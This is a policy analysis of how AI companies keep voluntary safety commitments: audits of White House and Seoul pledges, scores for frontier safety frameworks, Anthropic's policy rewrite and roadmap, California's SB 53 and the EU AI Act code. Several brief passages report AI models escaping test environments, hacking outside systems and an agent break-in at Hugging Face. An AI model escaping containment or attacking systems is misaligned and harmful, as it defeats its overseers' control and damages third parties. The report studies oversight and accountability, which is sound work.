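The EU's financial authorities issue non-binding guidance that comes with a duty to explain non-compliance. The European Banking Authority and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets address guidelines to national supervisors and financial companies, who must "make every effort to comply". Within two months, each national supervisor has to say whether it complies or intends to, and give reasons if it does not. The European authorities publish the answers in compliance tables.

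Supervisors sometimes refuse to follow such guidance. In 2016 Britain's regulators accepted the European Banking Authority's guidelines on pay except the requirement that all firms, including small ones, apply the EU's limit on bonuses. They had to say so publicly, whereas an American company that departs from FDA guidance usually explains itself only to the FDA.

Once a national supervisor accepts a guideline, banks face much the same pressure as those in Parrillo's study. In 2017, France's banking regulator announced that it complied with guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products, and that it expected the companies it supervised to make every effort to comply. The French Banking Federation went to court. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the guidelines were not binding, but held that national courts could ask it to rule on whether they were valid. Non-binding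 status therefore gives European guidelines less protection from legal challenge than a disclaimer often gives American guidance.

The compliance tables record what supervisors say they do or intend to do, so they are not evidence of what banks do. A supervisor can adopt a guideline on paper without checking whether any bank follows it. The tables also count countries equally. If 26 of 27 national supervisors accept a guideline and the exception is France, the table shows 96 percent compliance, even though the supervisor of some of Europe's largest banks has not accepted it.

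## Audits of AI companies' voluntary safety promises

There are no official compliance tables for AI companies' voluntary promises, so outsiders rely mainly on researchers who score the documents that companies publish. Some of these audits measure whether companies did what they promised, and others measure how much they promised. A low score can therefore mean either that a company did not keep its promises or that it promised little.

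### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The study turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count.

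The average score was 53 percent and the median was 50 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 percent). Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
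| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |

The first row is misleading because half the companies make no audio or image models, so they got the points for marking such content without doing anything. Leaving this commitment out lowers the overall average to 47 percent. Security comes last in either version of the scores, but its average depends on Palantir's score, which is full marks in the detailed scores and zero in the paper's summary, where the security average is 17 percent.

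A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. This distinction matters most for security, because publishing details of a company's defenses may help attackers. The second commitment in the table was the only promise to publish something, so it is the only one for which a missing document is itself a likely breach. The 64 percent in that row is therefore the audit's best measure of compliance.

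Even that figure is open to dispute, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, while the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time, such as GPT-4. A company that never built a more powerful model could say it had nothing to report.

### Vague promises and costly promises

Companies did not score worse overall on vague promises. The commitment on risks to society asks them to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues call all four promises exceptionally broad, yet companies averaged 55 percent on them. A promise to extend existing rewards for reporting flaws to AI systems is much clearer, but companies averaged only 34 percent on the commitment that includes it.

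The scoring probably favored vague promises. Where a promise set no standard, the researchers gave credit for steps that met a minimum, even if the company also did things that worked against the promise's goal. Meta earned the child protection point by working with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. For trust and safety teams, by contrast, the researchers required evidence of adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection qualified.

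Cost seems to explain companies' compliance better than vagueness does, though the audit did not measure cost. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. The same commitment covers safety evaluations, but only five companies reported theirs. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every type of risk on the White House's list, and only they earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which need not cost much.

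The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. The audit has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't measure how much the commitments changed their conduct. The researchers' automated searches also covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so some of the conduct they credited may be older than the promise, by as much as 18 months in Apple's case.

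Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them before discussing the rest. This is only moderate agreement, since two people who awarded points at random, at the same overall rate, would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

Companies also disagreed with the researchers about what the promises meant. Eight companies had published material on how they were meeting the commitments. Meta counted public reports on its models as information sharing, while Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing that went beyond publication. The commitment is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", which arguably allows either reading. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not say whether the program covered its AI systems, so it got no point.

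### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the text of twelve companies' frameworks, which can be done without knowing anything about the companies' conduct. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance.

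The median score was 18 percent and the mean about 19. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, for its policy before the 2026 rewrite, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could promise far more by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

The frameworks were strongest on how companies decide whether to develop or deploy a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent. They were weakest on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, where none scored above 10 percent. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

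These scores don't measure compliance, since a company could score 90 percent and break every promise. They are closer to a measure of depth, but an imperfect one, because a company that wrote down its existing habits in firm language would score well without having to change anything. The scoring also directly rewards clarity, since "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

Some deep promises may also be easy to keep. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may face less pressure to act on what they write. A promise to halt development at a dangerous level of capability requires nothing of a company whose models never get near that level.

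The scores also depend on what the researchers choose to measure. In this study, Meta scores 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind the same score but Meta only 5 percent, because it also counts things such as safety research. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 percent.

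### Promises that are hard to break

Vague text makes compliance hard to judge because an outsider can't tell what would count as a breach. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that could greatly speed up AI research. An earlier version of its framework gave the example of research moving at twice its 2020–2024 rate. The next version has only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If a model made research go two and a half times as fast, an outsider could have argued that it crossed the old threshold, but under the new text the company could answer that the increase is not substantial.

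Permissive wording can make a commitment impossible to breach. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI says that it "may" give vetted experts unredacted versions of its publications, so it complies whether or not it shares them.

Changes like these can raise a company's compliance rate without improving its conduct. Suppose a company makes ten promises and keeps six. If it rewrites the other four to say that it "may" do those things, and changes nothing else, its compliance rate rises from 60 to 100 percent. Stelling and colleagues caution that weaker wording does not prove that a company's practices have weakened, and that some changes may correct badly designed promises. But they found no clear justification for these revisions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company was fixing a flawed promise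 or reducing its commitment.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July. The index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, covering promises and conduct, among other things. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, using evidence gathered up to June 3, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator.

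Scores run from 0 to 4.3, as in American university grades. The nine companies averaged about 1.27. Anthropic scored highest at 2.66, a C+, and the French company Mistral scored lowest at 0.33, an F. Going by the letter grades, companies did best on sharing information and worst on planning for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, where six of the nine failed.

The table compares the three audits for companies that appear in either of the first two, or that signed the Seoul commitments and appear in the index. It leaves out companies with only one score.

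| Company | White House promises kept, on public evidence | Strength of framework text | Safety index, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not rated |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not rated |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

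The companies rank in nearly the same order in the first two columns, although one concerns conduct and the other text. This may be because companies that take safety more seriously both promise more and do more. But companies that publish more would also do well in both columns, and the audits can't distinguish between these explanations.

The index rewards openness even more directly, because one of its indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A company that kept all its safety promises could therefore still lose credit for not endorsing the letter.

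The graders include the founders of two campaigning organizations, and the institute works to reduce extreme risks from AI. A panel with other views might weigh the same evidence differently. The audits also overlap, since the index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Its clearest finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. This finding doesn't require trusting the companies' claims, because it comes from comparing their successive documents.

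### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments include one promise that is easy to check. Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Most met the deadline, but xAI had only a draft by then and published its final version in August 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had not published a framework, including all three from China.

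Stelling and colleagues name six of the eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two appear to be IBM and Samsung, which could perhaps argue that they don't build the most advanced models. That argument is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), because the safety index includes both as leading developers. Neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published a framework by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

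A compliance rate of 60 percent is low for a promise that a company can keep by publishing a single document. The promise may still have had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, but the other nine companies with frameworks published their first one afterward. Some of those nine might have done so anyway, as customers and governments began to ask about safety. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have no frameworks, but companies unwilling to write one had good reason not to sign.

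We can also infer little about a framework's content from the fact that a company published it. Cohere's and Anthropic's each count as one published framework, although Cohere's scores about a quarter as much as Anthropic's.

### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outside checks on whether companies follow their safety frameworks "remain limited". Most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and there are no standardized external audits. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a danger threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. This is some evidence that companies follow even burdensome parts of their frameworks, though it comes from the companies themselves.

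The companies' own answers are cautious. The safety index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's survey response, and gives Meta's the same status. It lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being implemented, two years after Seoul.

Missing documentation has caused the most visible disputes. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers usually describe a model's abilities and test results. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a broken promise, because xAI stated in its framework that it would share evaluation results. They also note that Grok 4 exceeded cybersecurity thresholds in the framework's February draft, and that the final version, published a month after the model's release, omitted those thresholds. Because the framework was still a draft when Grok 4 was released, xAI could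 say that it wasn't yet committed to anything, so calling a framework a "draft" may protect a company much as calling it "non-binding" does.

Google's case was less serious. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first version was experimental. Whether the card was late depends on whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release.

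### No binding comparison group

Every promise in these audits was voluntary. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent under the same White House commitments, so something other than the voluntary label must explain most of the gap. But the label could still have lowered every company's score. If all 16 companies would have scored ten points higher without it, the differences between them would be the same.

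*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares voluntary AI commitments with binding regimes. Rost rated six arrangements that govern AI, or have been proposed as models for governing it, on six qualities, such as whether anyone can hold the governed party to account. AI companies' voluntary commitments failed on four of the six qualities, more than any other arrangement, while the FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI failed on none.

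This comparison can't show that binding rules produce better conduct. Rost rated institutions, not companies' conduct, and was the only rater. Part of the result is also true by definition, since the commitments fail on accountability largely because no outside body can penalize a breach. Rost adds that voluntary commitments apply to the most capable AI systems in the sample, so the ratings can't separate the effect of weak rules from the effect of such systems being hard to oversee.

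The Chinese companies in the safety index are the closest these audits come to a comparison group, because binding Chinese rules cover some of what the index measures. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to those rules. Both companies scored about 0.9 without publishing a framework, while xAI published one and scored lower. But DeepSeek, which is also subject to Chinese law, scored only 0.47, and three companies are too few to separate the law's effect from other differences between the companies.

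## Frontier safety frameworks whose status changed

In January 2026, a California law began requiring the largest AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to stop training or releasing models that it couldn't make safe enough.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 protections, which guard against misuse and theft, and Anthropic couldn't put them in place at once, the company would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard. Anthropic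 never defined the next level, ASL-4, in detail, so the promise to pause was mostly implied for more powerful models.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that the original 2023 policy had allowed something like this only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened the exception in 2024 but kept the prominent promise.

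Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or release them | Anthropic would delay them in certain competitive situations |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still promised, whatever competitors do |
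| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | Required once AI could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its requirements | Anthropic need not follow the industry-wide recommendations |
| Plans for new safeguards | Mostly left to later versions | Roadmap with target dates, "not hard commitments" |
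| Public assessment of risk | Summaries when Anthropic released a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |

If competitors have weak safeguards, Anthropic could act the same way under either version of its policy. But the new version lets it leave out the stronger safeguards without having to invoke the escape clause and admit the danger, which the old version required.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders will usually know even less, so they would struggle to show that Anthropic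 had broken these promises.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

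Anthropic also complained that governments had done little. It argued that it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone, and cited the research organization RAND, which calls its top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 loosely, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also worried that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's staff to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold, since declaring that one had could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. He did not think they had made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

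On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If it had decided otherwise, it would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals, though it published a report on sabotage risks anyway. This case shows that a company can avoid breaking a firm promise by judging that the promise doesn't yet apply, but it isn't evidence that the promise distorted this decision.

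Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy's design. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Someone who joined Anthropic because it promised to pause, for example, can't get back the years they spent there. The escape clause weakens this complaint somewhat, but GovAI found that Anthropic had let people go on believing the commitment was binding. Mowshowitz expects the new policy to have some influence on the company, but describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

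GovAI's analysts first reacted negatively to the change but then became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old policy, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not follow. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

But they still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would have damaged its reputation more while the promise was in place. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised unconditionally to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals.

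How much the rewrite lowered this reputational penalty (*R* in the compliance inequality) depends on whether people had believed the old promise. Employees who had believed it had more trust to lose than those who thought Anthropic would never pause.

### A roadmap that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a better test of what a company does with goals it openly calls non-binding. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to the roadmap, and *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed, changed or retired. The table gives the outcomes, as of October 19, 2026, for the eight goals set in February.

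| Goal | Target date | Outcome | Logged changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two started by April 2 | Anthropic moved a follow-up deadline from May 15 to September 30 |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 | Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Met | Two new policy goals replaced it in October |
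| Check Claude's training and behavior against its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired with parts undone | Anthropic reworded a deadline for updates in July |
| Find flaws in safeguards as well as outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6 | None |
| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Pending | None |
| Record and analyze all critical AI development work | January 1, 2027 | Pending | None |
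| Improve security in many areas | July 1, 2027 | Pending | Anthropic added two areas in October |

Anthropic reports completing four of the eight goals. If it counts the retired goal as a failure, its final success rate will be between 50 and 88 percent, depending on how many of the three pending goals it completes.

The goals varied greatly in how much they required. The two due in April required Anthropic to choose and begin some projects and to write an internal report, and it had been "highly confident" that it could do both. The policy goal required it to publish proposals, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the proposals on June 10, three weeks before the deadline.

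The goal on outside testers was harder. Anthropic wanted an internal method that would match the combined results of everyone it pays for finding ways around its safeguards. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed, but finished almost three months early. It compared an automated system with outside testers on eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounty programs.

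The result is impressive, though Anthropic designed and judged the test itself. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison mentions only biological ones.

Anthropic meant the delayed security project to show how its work would change under extreme security. It promised an inventory of the parts needed, with early estimates of costs and timelines, by May 15. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to September 30 so that staff could work on broader security improvements. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the main aims but had not focused on physical security controls.

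Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. It gave shifting priorities as its main reason for the May change, so if that explanation is accurate, the change did not break this rule. Outsiders can't easily check whether it is accurate, since nearly every missed deadline could be described as a choice to do something else.

As part of a non-binding goal, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, its published description of how the model should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Flexibility was reasonable in this case, since a hard commitment would have forced the company to continue a check that seemed useless or formally amend its policy.

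Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments for Claude's safety less extensively than it intended. This was a clearer shortfall, and it involved a part of the goal in which Anthropic had expressed high confidence. Anthropic then retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date, while it considers which goals work best for alignment.

Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss missed roadmap goals in its Risk Reports, a self-imposed version of comply or explain. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap. Karnofsky expected embarrassment and annoyed managers to provide a strong incentive to meet the goals, even without the threat of a pause.

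Anthropic's conduct under its firmer policy provides a rough comparison. In October 2024 it reported falling short of the policy's exact requirements in four ways. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant threats did not warrant protection against such insiders.

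Anthropic therefore revised inconvenient requirements both before and after it adopted non-binding goals. These two records can't show which wording produced more safety work, because the goals differed and the company was growing quickly. Anthropic would have wanted some of the security improvements anyway, if only to protect its own secrets.

### Delays that no promise clearly required

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced the kind of delay that people had expected the old promise to produce. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei denied that a specific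 incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers for detecting misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on that decision and on the company's decision to limit employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

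The pause in releases has some basis in the current policy, because Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The training delay has less basis. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises a delay only in certain competitive situations and otherwise says it would "strongly consider pausing".

On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The old policy might have required more than the new one, because its closest equivalent threshold required security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had turned this requirement into a recommendation less than nine months before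 it reported reaching the new threshold.

Anthropic had also expected to achieve most of its roadmap goals by the time its models reached this point. At the time of the filing, it had retired one goal and had not reported completing three others.

The November delay partly resembles the pause that the old policy implied, because one purpose of the delay was to improve the security of model weights. But the old policy would have paused training until Anthropic met a standard. The November delay lasts at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

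Anthropic may have acted because its leaders thought the danger had grown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. That summer, models from several companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked into outside systems.

Reputation offers another explanation. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Rivals then become more interested in those practices, he writes. If he is right, Anthropic can gain from responsible conduct that it never promised.

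Amodei also presented the delays as first steps toward following rules he wants Congress to adopt, including a power to block dangerous training. Johnson reports that the House Democratic leader had named AI regulation a top priority for the party's new majority. Anthropic may therefore have been preparing for binding rules or trying to influence them, as companies sometimes do before a voluntary standard becomes law.

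Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same period, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's framework contains firmly worded rules about deploying dangerous models, while Anthropic's now contains few unconditional ones. The two companies acted similarly despite this difference, which suggests that the summer's incidents and public pressure mattered more than the wording. But two companies are too few to establish this, and they may have had different reasons.

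These cases also don't show how often companies release models they should have delayed, because companies have reason to announce a delay made for safety and to keep quiet about any serious doubts they had about a model they released.

Even if Anthropic pauses as often as it would have under the old promise, employees, customers and rivals can no longer rely on that promise to know in advance what Anthropic will do. A competitor that would slow down only if Anthropic did can't count on a delay that Amodei may end in January.

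### Laws that make companies follow their frameworks

California's SB 53, by contrast, made these frameworks legally binding for some developers. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover topics including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models.

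The law also requires these companies to:

- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, or earlier
- send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

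A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Lawfare, startups dispute whether the revenue thresholds in such laws spare them the cost of compliance.

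SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they write, but it sets no minimum level of safety. A company that commits to testing each model for four weeks could violate the law by stopping after three weeks, while a company that commits to testing for as long as it considers appropriate might not violate it by stopping after three days.

The penalties are small for the companies covered. Even the smallest has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the $1 million maximum fine for one violation. If delaying a model would cost a company $50 million, the fine alone would not change its decision, even if the company were certain to be fined. The law probably influences companies more through publicity, or because managers and engineers dislike breaking the law whatever the fine.

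In an early dispute under the law, a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with an ability to act alone for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Vague wording in a framework can therefore still protect a company after the framework becomes legally binding.

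California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The state could prove this without showing that OpenAI broke its own framework, so the allegation does not directly test the new duty to follow such a framework.

### Separate documents for the law

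When promises become legally binding, companies have a reason to promise less, or to put their more ambitious promises outside the binding document. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties alongside its voluntary policy, and OpenAI publishes a separate document for regulators. When online platforms faced stricter consequences under the EU's disinformation code, they cut their commitments by almost a third.

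Anthropic's timing fits this explanation, since it rewrote its voluntary policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since well before California passed the law. The separate compliance framework also let Anthropic limit its exposure without weakening the voluntary policy. Its stated concerns about competitors and impossible standards therefore seem a better explanation for dropping the pause promise than fear of a $1 million fine.

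The law is a more likely reason for having two documents, though this doesn't necessarily imply evasion. Anthropic explains that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while laws such as SB 53 define the term with specific thresholds. A single document would have to satisfy several legal definitions and need careful review whenever one changed.

Splitting the documents could protect ambitious goals. If missing any roadmap target broke the law, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have advised against publishing a research goal in which the company had only moderate confidence. But readers may give Anthropic credit for the voluntary document, while regulators can enforce only the other one.

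A researcher could test this by scoring both of a company's documents on the same criteria, then checking whether the legal one commits the company to less on the same risks. They could also compare frameworks from before and after SB 53 at companies just above and just below the revenue threshold, though there may be too few frontier developers near the threshold to show much.

### How a voluntary promise can create liability

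Other laws can still apply to a policy that a company calls voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It has often used this power to enforce privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking promises about users' privacy, and the company settled by accepting an order to change its practices. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order.

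How a company words a statement affects its legal risk. "We test every model before release" is a claim of fact, which is false if the company skipped a test. "We will test every model" can be deceptive if the company never intended to do it. "We aim to test every model" is harder to challenge, because a company can sincerely aim at something and fail. Labeling all three voluntary would do little to excuse the first if it were false.

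Consumer law, however, is poorly suited to promises about catastrophic risk. The FTC would have to show that a broken promise mattered to customers, and few casual Claude users have read Anthropic's policy on pausing. Business customers who chose a supplier for its safety record might have a stronger case.

Investors are another possible audience. American securities law bans materially misleading statements to them, but courts often treat general expressions of good intent as too vague to support a claim. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a case by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the company's ethics code was misleading because its chief executive had violated it. The court considered the code inherently aspirational. Anthropic could use a similar defense if investors sued over a missed roadmap goal, and the phrase "not hard commitments" would help.

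That defense would be weaker if Anthropic had falsely reported meeting a goal. The log entry on outside testers makes claims about the past, giving specific results from 24 comparisons. Reporting on a non-binding goal can therefore carry more legal risk than setting it.

Anthropic has had more reason to be careful about its statements since its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its share offering documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. US law protects many predictions by listed companies if they include meaningful warnings, but it does not protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic said in its filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress, based on expectations about future models. That statement is therefore subject to stricter legal rules than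 the voluntary policy that defines the threshold.

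## The codes of practice under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets developers' duties in law and leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code, whereas California holds large AI developers to whatever safety frameworks they write themselves. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose AI, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the companies it covers.

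### How a voluntary code rests on binding duties

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, with some exemptions for open-source ones. A provider must keep technical documentation that regulators can request, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

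Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms. Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or whether outsiders should do some of it. Under Article 56, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, encourages companies and experts to draw up codes that fill in such details. The Commission then assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes its conclusion. In August 2025, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives found the general-purpose code adequate.

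If the code had been late or inadequate, the Commission could have issued binding common rules in its place. This gave companies a reason to help write a workable code, much as drug makers had a reason to accept the FDA's request on animal antibiotics. The Commission can also formally approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU, a phrase the Act doesn't define.

A signatory that breaks a commitment in the code does not automatically break the Act. For example, the code generally expects outside experts to help evaluate the riskiest models. A company that skipped this step could still argue that its own tests satisfied Article 55. The code is therefore non-binding even for companies that sign it, but a company that departs from it must show in another way that it obeyed the law.

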